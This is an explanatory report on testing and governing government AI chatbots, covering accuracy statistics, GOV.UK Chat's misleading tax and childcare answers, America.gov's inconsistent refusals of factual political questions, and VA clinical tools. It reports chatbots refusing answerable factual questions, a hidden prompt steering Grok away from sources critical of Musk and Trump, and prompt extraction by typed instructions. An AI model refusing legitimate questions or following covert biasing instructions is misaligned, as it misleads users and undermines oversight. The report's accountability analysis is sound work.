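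Next, the agency sets a pass mark before anyone runs the test. A single percentage is not enough, because it would count a wrong office address the same as a wrong evacuation instruction. An agency could require 95% of all answers to be correct and allow no dangerous ones. It should also ask each question several times, because the replies vary.

Measuring a chatbot's accuracy also requires a rule for refusals. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions that it ought to answer, gets 80 right and 2 wrong, and declines the other 18. Its accuracy is 80% if refusals are counted and about 98% if they are left out. New York's technology office and its auditors disagreed over much the same choice of denominator. The fairest rule counts a refusal as a failure when the documents contain the answer, and as a success when the question is outside the chatbot's scope and the chatbot sends the user to the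 right place. AVA should decline to represent anyone in court, but if someone reports domestic violence, it should direct them to help as well as explain that it covers only probate.

The agency then repeats the test whenever the model, the instructions or the documents change. Martin expects regular checks on AVA as OpenAI retires old models and introduces new ones. Beagle Plus's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% when its developers moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, though they also improved its search. Another update could make answers worse. The agency can retest only if it knows about the change, so its contract has to require the supplier to give notice. Sacramento County asks vendors in its *AI FactSheet* form how often they update their models and whether a customer may stay on the current one.

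### How little a short test proves

A chatbot that gets one question in ten wrong has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing a 20-question test without a mistake.

More generally, a chatbot with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of answering n questions without an error. To estimate how high the true error rate could be despite a perfect score, statisticians commonly find the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for larger tests.

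| Questions, all answered correctly | True error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 91 | 3.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,338 | 0.2% |

An assistant that answers all 20 test questions correctly could still give about 139 wrong answers if 1,000 people each ask it one question. With 200 correct answers out of 200, that figure falls to about 15. If the assistant gets one of 20 test questions wrong, its true error rate could be as high as 22%. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) is the source for the last row, which uses the number of in-scope questions whose answers the British government assistant's team reviewed in one study.

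These figures assume that the test questions are a random sample of what users ask, but Alaska's 16 were not. The team included questions that AVA had already got wrong, which makes the list harder than average, but LawDroid had also worked on AVA's answers to the original questions, which makes it easier. A perfect score would be useful after a model change because it would show that old faults had not returned, but it would reveal little about questions nobody has tried. The list could also miss a serious decline. If a new model doubled AVA's error rate from 5% to 10%, AVA would still have a 19% chance of answering all 16 questions correctly.

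No test can establish the 100% accuracy that Marz wanted. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 correct answers in a row, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Checking enough answers is more feasible once real people are using the system, because the court keeps transcripts. Staff could draw 25 random questions a week and have an attorney check the answers. After 12 weeks they would have 300, which would take 25 hours to check at five minutes each. A limited pilot could supply the same sample before general release. Random samples contain few of the rarest and most dangerous questions, so those need a separate list. Runyon similarly recommends sampling answers for human review and looking more closely at high-risk conversations.

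### When to set the criteria

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies how governments use AI, told Carollo that an agency should decide how well a chatbot must perform before it chooses a vendor. Ideally, an independent third party would write the benchmarks. Setting the standard first lets the agency put the same questions to every bidder and write the required score into the contract. New York's auditors cited no such score in any MyCity contract. An agency that sets the standard after launch also has reasons to be lenient. By the time Carollo tested Ask CAL FIRE, the governor had praised it publicly and Cal Fire planned to keep it until at least 2027.

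A buyer without its own criteria has to rely on what vendors report about themselves. On Sacramento County's form, the vendor fills in the performance measures and current scores. Many governments now use documents like this to vet AI products, but *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is little evidence on how people produce and use them in practice. A score of 95% on questions the vendor chose may be no guide to how well an assistant answers questions about probate in Alaska.

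Alaska's experience supports the opposing view, that agencies often can't specify what they need until they have seen a system work. Marz began by wanting a chatbot as good as a human helper and learned only through testing that this was out of reach. The team would not have thought to put "no condolences" in a tender, and it had to run its 91 questions before it learned that repeating them was impractical. If the court had written "100% accurate" into a contract at the start, it would have had to reject every product or ignore its own rule. Even Drew Jackson, who led the work on Beagle Plus and advises others to "begin with the end in mind", found that his project's aims kept changing as the technology improved.

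Both views are right about different criteria. Cal Fire could have given every bidder some requirements before seeing a chatbot, such as answering evacuation questions from people near a wildfire and limiting how old a containment figure could be. Tone, the range of subjects and the amount of checking that staff can sustain are much harder to settle in advance. A sensible agency would therefore write its minimum requirements and a list of dangerous errors before inviting bids, pay for a short trial, and set the remaining standards before committing to a public launch. The DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* has stages where this would fit: a request for information before the tender, evaluation factors within it, and monitoring after the award.

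An agency that leaves anything to be decided after the trial risks setting its standard to match whatever the product achieved. The Alaska court did lower its standard, but it also narrowed what AVA offers and let a three-month project run for more than a year. That would be harder for an agency trying to launch before the fire season.

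## GOV.UK Chat and the accuracy of answers about British public services

The British government built its own assistant, GOV.UK Chat, instead of buying a finished one. It answers questions about tax, benefits, driving, childcare and other public services inside the GOV.UK app, the phone version of the government's main website. The integrator is the Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that also runs GOV.UK. GDS staff write the system prompt, run the search, set the filters and keep the logs. Anthropic provides the model, which runs on Amazon's servers.

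### Two pilots and a launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built a first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. Nearly 70% of early users found it useful, but the tests also exposed problems with accuracy and safety, according to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In 2024 GDS ran a larger pilot on the website, with links from 30 pages for businesses, and 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. That version used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. For the second pilot, in 2025, GDS moved to Anthropic's Claude and put the assistant in a test version of the app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks.

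GDS opened the assistant to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May with a post called *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users by then, so fewer than 2% of them had tried the assistant. GDS still called it experimental in August, in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

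### How the assistant produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat searches only GOV.UK guidance. GDS describes how it prepares this material in *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), its entry in the UK's register of algorithmic tools. The process starts with more than 700,000 pages, removes those likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot, and keeps about 100,000. The software splits these into roughly 700,000 passages and keeps the headings with each one, so that it stays clear which benefit a phrase like "this benefit" refers to. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the search index. That should prevent the kind of delay that left Cal Fire's chatbot with a six-day-old containment figure.

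A filter first checks the user's question and rejects anything resembling a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK can answer, and chooses how to respond. After the web pilot, GDS added the option of asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question.

For an ordinary question, the software looks for passages with a similar meaning and ranks more current and authoritative types of document higher. Claude writes an answer from those passages, or a partial answer if they don't cover everything. Another model call then checks the draft for advice, tone and quality, and the software withholds drafts that fail. The user waits 10.7 seconds on average and gets links to the pages used for the answer.

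### What 90% accuracy means

GDS reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS deserves credit for using such a demanding definition, and it explains that many of the failures answered only part of a question. If the 90% comes from the 1,338 in-scope questions that the team reviewed in the app pilot, its sampling error is less than two percentage points either way.

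GDS also reports that the assistant answers 88% of in-scope questions, but doesn't say whether the 90% includes the unanswered ones. If the 90% covers only answered questions, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none.

An average across all topics can also hide which topics the errors are in. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) points out that the 90% figure doesn't show whether the errors affect trivial questions or someone's tax, visa or benefits. Since the soft launch, people have asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Tax and benefits have many thresholds and exceptions, so a partly right answer can cost someone money.

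### The £100,000 question

Under Tax-Free Childcare, the government tops up what working parents pay for registered childcare. As GOV.UK Chat launched, The Times reported a test in which someone asked how a rise in their income from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect their eligibility. According to Bearing & Course Advisory's account, the assistant replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

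A parent who expects an adjusted net income of more than £100,000 in the tax year loses access to the scheme completely. Adjusted net income is all taxable income minus certain reliefs, such as pension contributions, according to the investment firm AJ Bell. A Treasury minister told Parliament that the limit applies to each person, not to the household (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Childcare* (2025)). A couple with £99,000 each can therefore qualify, while a couple with £101,000 and £20,000 cannot.

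The answer for the person in the test depends on facts that the question left out:

| Salary after the rise | Other income | Pension contributions that qualify for relief | Adjusted net income | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | None | None | £100,000 | Yes, exactly at it |
| £100,000 | £500 bonus | None | £100,500 | No |
| £100,000 | £500 bonus | £2,000 | £98,500 | Yes |

The assistant's conclusion could be correct if read literally, since £100,000 is not more than £100,000. DSIT may have had this in mind when it responded to Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer who had told The Times that the assistant gave misleading answers on tax. The department disputed his description and said the assistant had responded appropriately to his questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*.

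This is a poor defence of the childcare answer. Someone who asks about a rise from £99,000 to £100,000 has very likely heard that something happens at £100,000, and the assistant told them not to worry about it. A useful reply would have stated the limit, explained that earning one more pound could end the support, and asked about other earnings and pension contributions. The consumer organisation Which? found a similar problem when its writer asked whether people start paying tax at £12,570 a year. The assistant answered no, which is true of that exact figure but could mislead someone who wants to know when deductions begin.

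The guidance behind the childcare answer was authoritative, but limiting a model to good documents only controls what it can read. The search might have found passages about who can apply but missed the one about income, leading the model to treat the gap as "no limit". Or the model might have had the right passage but left the limit out because "over £100,000" seemed not to apply to £100,000. The step that can ask for clarification probably didn't help because the question looked clear and contained a precise figure.

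The final check can also miss this problem, because an answer can match its sources sentence by sentence and still omit the condition that matters most. The GDS team scores "groundedness" (whether an answer follows the retrieved text) separately from "factual completeness". The filters stopped all 508 attempts in the pilots to trick the assistant into harmful replies, but that result doesn't show whether the assistant gives complete answers to ordinary questions, such as a parent's question about childcare.

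GDS should be able to find out which fault occurred, because it stores each question, the answer and details of the individual model responses for 12 months. In its reported response, DSIT defended the answers but did not explain how the assistant produced them.

GDS's data scientists rule out fixes for single queries because the assistant covers so much guidance, so GDS cannot write in a correct answer to this question either. That policy makes sense, but it still allows a general rule, such as always stating a threshold when the user's figure is close to it.

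### More missing conditions

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested GOV.UK Chat with common tax questions in May 2026. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), LITRG reports that the assistant gave a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, but said that giving a house to a sister would not give rise to capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so there may be tax to pay.

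Another question asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension had to give back their heating payment. The assistant began with a confident no. However, the charge applies to people whose total taxable income is over £35,000, so another £2,001 of taxable income would change the answer to yes. The assistant then suggested checking the threshold, but people who read only the first line would miss this. LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% on tax, though it cautions that its sample was small.

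Which? asked the assistant how income tax works on rent. The answer covered the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the reporting limits, but it didn't mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and their actual expenses. It also left out new digital reporting rules for landlords who earn more than £50,000. When Which? asked about those rules directly, the assistant gave the thresholds and dates. The guidance was therefore in its collection, but either the search or the model did not connect it with the first question.

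Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* compares the chatbot with consumer AI assistants, not with helpline staff, so its results don't support his claim. Bearing & Course Advisory also objects to comparing the chatbot with human advisers, because an adviser can ask for missing details, look at a person's records or pass a hard case to a specialist. GDS is working on a way to hand users over to departmental staff.

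### The Open Data Institute's study

GOV.UK Chat uses a language model to give the public government guidance, but many people ask a general chatbot instead. Researchers led by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, measured how well general models answer such questions. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers from them, using posts from Reddit and other forums as a guide to how people phrase things. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs.

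The team then put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and 500 questions to each of four OpenAI models that were harder to access. A small language model split every answer into separate claims and checked each claim against the reference answer. If an answer makes N claims, the reference supports S of them, and the reference itself contains K facts, then:

- precision = S / N
- recall = S / K, capped at 1
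- score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an answer makes eight claims, six of them supported, and the reference contains six facts, the answer has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and a score of about 0.86.

Without example answers to imitate, the models' average scores ranged from 0.75 (Kimi-K2-Instruct) to 0.87 (Claude 4.5 Haiku), though these are not percentages of correct answers. Nine of the 11 models scored 0.92 or more on at least half their answers, but a minority of much worse answers lowered their averages. Refusal rates ranged from zero to 1.4%. The tool that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 0.7% of valid answers, so some recorded refusals may have been valid answers.

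In the Open Data Institute's examples of bad answers, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly told users that they needed a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines the correct deadline.

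The score has a weakness that matters for errors like the childcare one. Recall counts every supported claim, even when several cover the same fact. Suppose a reference answer has four facts, one of them an income limit, and a model makes six true claims that elaborate on the other three. Precision is 1, recall is capped at 1, and the answer gets a perfect score without mentioning the limit. The researchers chose the measure partly to penalise repetition, but the published formula doesn't penalise it when every repeated claim is true.

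The ODI's data also seem to give only weak support to its conclusion that models became less accurate after seeing three example answers. In the published scores, six models got worse and five got better, and the average across all 11 fell only from 0.813 to 0.810.

The ODI tested models without GOV.UK Chat's search, question sorting or filters. The Claude model it tested was 4.5 Haiku, while GDS's register entry lists Claude Sonnet 4. The study's scores therefore can't serve as an error rate for GOV.UK Chat. The service leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, far more than any model in the study, and much of that difference probably comes from what GDS built around the model. The ODI argues on its report page that for questions like these "no advice is better than bad advice". However, the charity example closely resembles the childcare answer. Even when retrieval supplies the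 right rule, the assistant still has to identify which fact about the user is missing.

### What the transparency record discloses about suppliers

British government bodies publish records of certain algorithmic tools under a common standard. GDS's record for GOV.UK Chat lists Anthropic as the only third party. According to the record, Anthropic's staff discussed GDS's plans, offered suggestions and provided engineering support, through an arrangement GDS calls the "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle". The record gives no price or promised level of accuracy, and mentions no duty on Anthropic to correct a wrong answer or pay for its consequences.

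Amazon does much more of the daily work but isn't listed in the third-party entry. According to the technical description, Amazon's cloud service hosts the model, the database and the search index, and Amazon also made the model that the search uses to compare meanings. GDS uses a Google service to analyse questions and answers.

The record and GDS's *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice* are clearest about data. Claude runs in Amazon accounts that GDS controls, and Anthropic has no access to the questions or answers. This protects users, but it also means Anthropic couldn't investigate the childcare answer unless GDS gave it the log.

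The published record for GOV.UK Chat lists a senior responsible owner (the Director of Products and Services), the exact version of the model, the tests that GDS ran and the risks it identified. That is far more than New York published about MyCity. The record doesn't include the system prompt or the accuracy figure, and GDS has kept its test questions private. GDS claims that the assistant beats "industry standards" but doesn't name them.

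The record is also out of date. GDS published it on 7 October 2025, when it planned a four-week test for at most 2,000 people, and the same description was still online in June 2026, after every user of the app had gained access. GDS designed the system to allow switching to newer models, so readers can't rely on the record to learn which one it uses now. Under "appeals and review", GDS notes only that the tool makes no decisions. A parent who received a wrong answer about childcare therefore has nothing to appeal until the tax authority makes a decision.

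At the end of January 2026, the government announced partnerships with Anthropic and Meta to develop more AI assistants for public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. At the launch of the ODI's study, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that Britain may be adopting AI faster than it is learning to use it, particularly when it comes to accountability.

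### Whether building in-house makes responsibility clearer

The Government Digital Service (GDS) is responsible for explaining and fixing errors in GOV.UK Chat's answers because it controls the search, the prompt and the filters, chooses the model and holds the log. It can't blame an integrator, and no contractor can refuse to show it the instructions.

The documents are a partial exception. GDS runs GOV.UK, but departments write the guidance, and one answer for a new parent may combine material from the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department (Government Digital Service, 2025). The tax authority has to correct any error on a tax page, but GDS has to fix an answer that combines correct pages wrongly. A parent who calls the tax helpline about such an answer may reach someone who has never seen it, because only GDS's AI team has access to the conversations.

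Building in-house also removes a useful check. An agency that buys an assistant can test it before accepting it, as the Alaska courts did, and has a reason to be strict with the seller. GDS defined accuracy, organised the scoring and recommended wider access based on the results. It did bring in the AI Security Institute, but to test safety and resistance to misuse, and the institute belongs to the same department. LITRG and Which? tested the tax answers only after the public had access. GDS could partly make up for this by publishing a sample of its test questions with the scored answers.

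GDS assigns the financial risk just as clearly, but to the user. It tells people in *GOV.UK Chat: terms and conditions* (2025), "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers". GDS's *GOV.UK app: terms and conditions*, which also covers the assistant, excludes liability for loss, even from negligence, as far as the law allows. Whether someone could still recover money depends on British rules about wrong official advice. Which? thinks a chatbot error would be unlikely to overturn a tax penalty when the app keeps telling users to check.

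A user who wanted to try would need to prove what the assistant had told them. According to Which?, the app keeps conversations for 90 days, and GDS deletes its logs after 12 months. Someone who asked in May 2026 about income for the tax year ending in April 2027 may not have to file a return until January 2028, about eight months after GDS deletes the record. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) also tells users that clearing old chats makes answers more accurate, though it removes their own copy. LITRG recommends taking screenshots.

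## America.gov and the change in its answers after launch

President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single starting point for US federal services. Its chatbot draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each answer, as Stan reported in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (2026). People can ask about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, according to Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026). The site only gives information for now, but the government plans to add applications, enrolment and renewals in 2027.

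The National Design Studio, a White House office, built the site. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs it. So the studio was the integrator and GSA is the agency, but it is unclear which of them can now change the chatbot's instructions. At the launch, Trump also signed an executive order giving the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until about 28 December, to tell other agencies how to connect their services. Section 2(e) of the order promises that the AI used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026).

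### Two days of answers

Reporters first asked the chatbot about subjects on which Trump disputes the official record. It told the Associated Press that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, also quotes it as saying that recent warming comes largely from human emissions and that the Constitution limits a president to two election wins. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave this reply when the reporters asked again about the 2020 election, and when they asked about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.

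The chatbot refused some questions at certain times and answered them at others. On Tuesday morning it answered that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025, contrary to Trump's claim. It refused the question that afternoon and was answering similar ones again by evening, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), a newsletter post critical of the administration. At about 9:15 on Wednesday morning, the chatbot told an Axios reporter that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". When a colleague in Arkansas asked the same question, it answered that Joe Biden had won. By late afternoon the first reporter was getting answers like those from the launch, according to *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026).

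Reports conflict on whether the chatbot was still answering questions about inflation on Wednesday. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that the chatbot told CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale on Tuesday that Trump had not inherited the worst inflation in history, but refused to answer the question on Wednesday. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the news agency AFP asked about a similar claim on Wednesday, and the chatbot answered with a plain "No" and cited official price data. Both accounts may be right, since the wording differed and the chatbot was treating users differently.

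| Subject | Answer on 29 September | Answer on 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who won in 2020 | Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232; refusals began during the launch | Refusals for some users and "Biden" for others; Lotz got answers again by late afternoon |
| The events of 6 January 2021 | People broke into the Capitol | Refusal in the morning, the original answer by late afternoon |
| Where Barack Obama was born | Hawaii | Refusal in the morning, "Hawaii" by late afternoon |
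| Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | No | Refusal to Dale, "No" to AFP |

Legum lists other answers that contradicted the president. The chatbot replied that federal authorities do not require children to have 72 vaccine injections, and that official data do not show Americans paying the world's lowest prices for prescription drugs. Trump had claimed that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under Biden, but the chatbot gave a figure of 139 for 2023. That figure covers one year and only Chapter 12, a type of bankruptcy reserved for family farmers and fishermen, so it isn't a full count of failed farms.

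The chatbot also made a factual mistake on the first day, calling the sitting president "former President Donald J. Trump", according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'woke' government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026). The phrase was correct from 2021 until January 2025, so it could have come from an old page or from the model's training data, as could the outdated figure for New York's minimum wage.

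The White House responded on Tuesday, before Wednesday's refusals, as Raw Story reported in *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). In an unsigned email, it promised updates with more features and "the most accurate information from the federal government". In a similar statement to Axios, it promised "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". It did not confirm or deny in either statement that anyone had changed the political answers.

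### What can change an assistant overnight

The integrator can change an assistant's answers without retraining the model by adding a sentence to the system prompt, such as "decline political questions". The instruction applies from the next conversation. The model then classifies each question as political or not, so a slight rewording can change whether the assistant declines to answer. A topic filter, by contrast, usually returns one fixed message for everything it blocks.

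The documents behind the assistant's answers can change while its settings stay the same. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, notes that the site's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. If one of those agencies rewrote a page about vaccines, the chatbot's answer could change without any change by GSA or the design studio. Gounder, a doctor, asked the chatbot 37 questions and found both correct and wrong answers.

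The operator can also switch to another model or send more questions to one of two models already in use. Answers can differ even if the operator changes nothing, because a model's answers ordinarily vary and the site may reuse stored answers for up to two hours.

| Possible cause | What repeated testing would show | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Refusals in varied wording that depend on how the user phrases the question | Dated versions of the prompt |
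| Topic filter | The same message for every question on the topic | Filter settings and a log of blocked questions |
| Different documents | New facts or links, or a reply that no information is available | Passages retrieved, with page versions |
| Another model | Changes in style and length on all subjects, including passports | Model name and version for each answer |
| Chance | A mix of answers and refusals at every hour, with no clear turning point | Many runs of the same question with fixed settings |
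| Stored answers | Word-for-word repeats that stop within two hours | Time at which the software created each answer |

Stored answers make informal tests hard to interpret. If one user happens to get a refusal and the site saves it, everyone who asks the same question over the next two hours could receive that refusal. Ten reporters could then seem to have confirmed a policy when they had all read the same saved answer. A better test would put 20 political questions and 20 questions about passports or pensions to the chatbot every three hours, in several wordings and from several places. The second set would help distinguish a new model, which would probably change those answers too, from an instruction about politics, which should not.

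### What reporters could establish

The reporting shows that the chatbot refused questions it had answered earlier and later answered some of them again, but not who or what caused this. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story attributes the changes to the White House, but the story reports only that the site began modifying its answers. Legum's subtitle calls the chatbot "censored". Dale wrote more cautiously that the administration "appears to have changed" it, and AFP called the cause unclear.

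The experts Lotz consulted also left several explanations open. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, suggested that the questions might lie close to the model's threshold for "too political", so that each response depended on chance. He also said the two models might treat the questions differently. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, accepted that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot refused to share its instructions.

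The wording of the refusals varied, which suggests that a model wrote them under a general instruction, since a simple filter would have printed the same notice each time. Missing documents are an unlikely cause of the refusals, because the chatbot cited its scope and did not claim to lack information. On launch day, it went from answering questions about the election and grocery prices to refusing them, which makes a deliberate change somewhat more likely than chance. Questions about grocery prices are not election commentary, so a hastily written instruction may have covered more than its author intended. These are inferences, and a rule that existed from the start but worked erratically could have produced much the same pattern.

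Even if someone did add an instruction, they may have just wanted to keep a site about passports and benefits out of political arguments, which is a good reason. But the chatbot's refusal was inconsistent with the rule it stated. It told Lotz that it answered questions about "official information" but declined to give a certified election result, which is official information.

### Which model was answering

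The site reportedly did not name its model, and a screenshot from launch day showed the chatbot calling itself Qwen, the name of a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. But Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, told CNBC that Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok power the site, according to Stan. Google confirmed Gemini's role in a blog post.

Gebbia's statement is much better evidence than the screenshot. A language model has no built-in way to look up which company made it, so it generates a name from patterns in its training data and whatever the system prompt contains. Training data now include many conversations in which chatbots introduce themselves, so a model can give a competitor's name. An integrator can also instruct a model to use any name, and a user can lead it towards one earlier in the conversation. A screenshot may leave out those earlier messages,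 or someone may have edited it.

None of this rules out Qwen, since a site can use a third model for a minor task such as sorting questions. Records of the calls to each model, invoices or a contract would settle the matter. An outsider could put the same several hundred questions to the chatbot and to known models and compare the replies, though the site's instructions and documents would make the comparison less reliable.

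The official account still leaves out much of what an investigator would need. It names Gemini and Grok, which are families of models, but doesn't identify the versions in use or show which one answers a given question. Oberoi describes Google as a "technology partner", which could mean it only supplies a model or also hosts the service. It is also unclear whether a contractor worked on the site. The British record for GOV.UK Chat gives the model version and the host.

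### A public record of changes

The public can't compare a chatbot's old and new instructions the way it can compare an edited web page with an archived copy. America.gov's privacy page promises that the site saves no conversations, according to Bureaucracy Times. That protects people who ask about their health or immigration status. But if the promise covers every log, the government can't check what the chatbot told someone last week, and the only evidence is whatever the user saved.

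A public record of changes would fill part of this gap. Suppose the invented city with the food stalls adds "Do not discuss fines" to its assistant's instructions on 3 March. The entry would give the time, the old and new wording, the reason and the official who approved the change. It would also include results from a fixed set of test questions run before and after, which might show that the assistant now refuses 12 of 200 questions it used to answer, including the one about late renewal. Entries for other changes would name the model version, the blocked topics, or the pages staff had added or removed. If each answer carried a version number, a stallholder who asked on 2 March could show which instructions had produced it.

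Grok's history shows how such a record can help. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in its system prompt, which its maker, xAI, left open to view, telling it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company reversed the change after users pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported. After a second unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. America.gov uses a Grok model, but the public can't see the instructions it receives there.

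The most obvious objection to publishing a chatbot's rules is security, because people who can read the rules can look for ways around them. This is a reasonable concern for filters that detect attacks, and an agency could reasonably record that it had changed such a filter while withholding the details. Security is a weaker reason to hide a whole system prompt, because an instruction such as declining questions about elections doesn't protect anything an attacker could steal. People have also tricked chatbots into revealing hidden prompts by typing instructions, and xAI and Anthropic both publish theirs.

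Manipulation is harder to deal with. A trade association that knew how the software ranks documents could press an agency to word a page so that the chatbot picks it up. Officials could also make the record misleading by publishing a harmless prompt and putting the controversial rule in a filter or in the model's training. The record would therefore have to cover every layer, and someone outside the agency, such as an inspector general, would need the power to compare it with the running system. Political opponents would also comb through each edit for signs of bias, and staff might put off sensible corrections to avoid the attention.

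Keeping a record current is also difficult, as the outdated British one shows. With 29,000 sources, software would have to log document changes automatically. GSA could record a change to Gemini or Grok only if the supplier reported it, and federal contracts would have to require suppliers to do so.

The case for publishing seems stronger, at least for system prompts, blocked topics and model versions. A public record would have shown within minutes whether anyone had added a rule about politics, though it would not have explained every odd answer on 29 and 30 September, since chance and stored copies may have played a part. The same information will matter more when people start enrolling in Medicare through the site. Robles reported in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (2026) that former government technology officials want to go further and change the systems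 that decide who is eligible for benefits. An unannounced instruction could then affect whether someone applies in time. The budget office could give the order's promise of transparency a definite meaning by requiring a change record in its December guidance.

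## The Department of Veterans Affairs and the reporting of errors

Reporters, auditors and advocacy groups found most of the wrong answers described so far. To find such errors itself, an agency needs users who report them and an office that collects the reports. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, gave its clinical staff two AI chat tools without a formal way to track the tools' mistakes.

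The users here are staff, not the public. A doctor or nurse pastes in notes about a patient, adds an instruction and gets back a draft note or a summary, which can then go into the patient's health record. A trained person therefore has a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm, but if they miss it, the next clinician reads it as part of the record.

### The tools and the review

VA built one of the tools, VA GPT, so it is both the integrator and the agency for that tool. The inspector general's reports don't name VA GPT's model or cloud host. Microsoft supplies the other tool, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, as a finished product, so Microsoft does most of the integrator's work. Neither tool could search the web at the time of the review, though VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can.

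VA's Office of Inspector General, which is independent of the department's management, opened a national review of the tools on 14 October 2025. Before finishing the review, it published a short memo on 15 January, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warning the head of VA's health service that the service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Task & Purpose, a military news site, noted that the memo gave no specific cases in which the tools had put patients at risk.

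The full report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June. Inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. They could not establish how many staff used the tools for clinical work, because VA had no way to measure it. An online discussion channel about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, which the inspectors treated as a rough guide to interest. Two employees had also built an application for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries. No central office checked these prompts, so a faulty one could spread to many clinicians.

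The report gives no error rate for either tool. It cites a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical notes, which found a 1.5% rate of invented content and a 3.5% rate of omitted relevant sentences. The researchers classed 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. Major inventions, at about 0.7%, were therefore almost as common as major omissions, at about 0.6%. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because a clinician has to check the original notes to see that something is missing. VA's tools could do better or worse than the system in that study.

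### A search that found nothing

VA's health service records medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which it shares with the Defense Department. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

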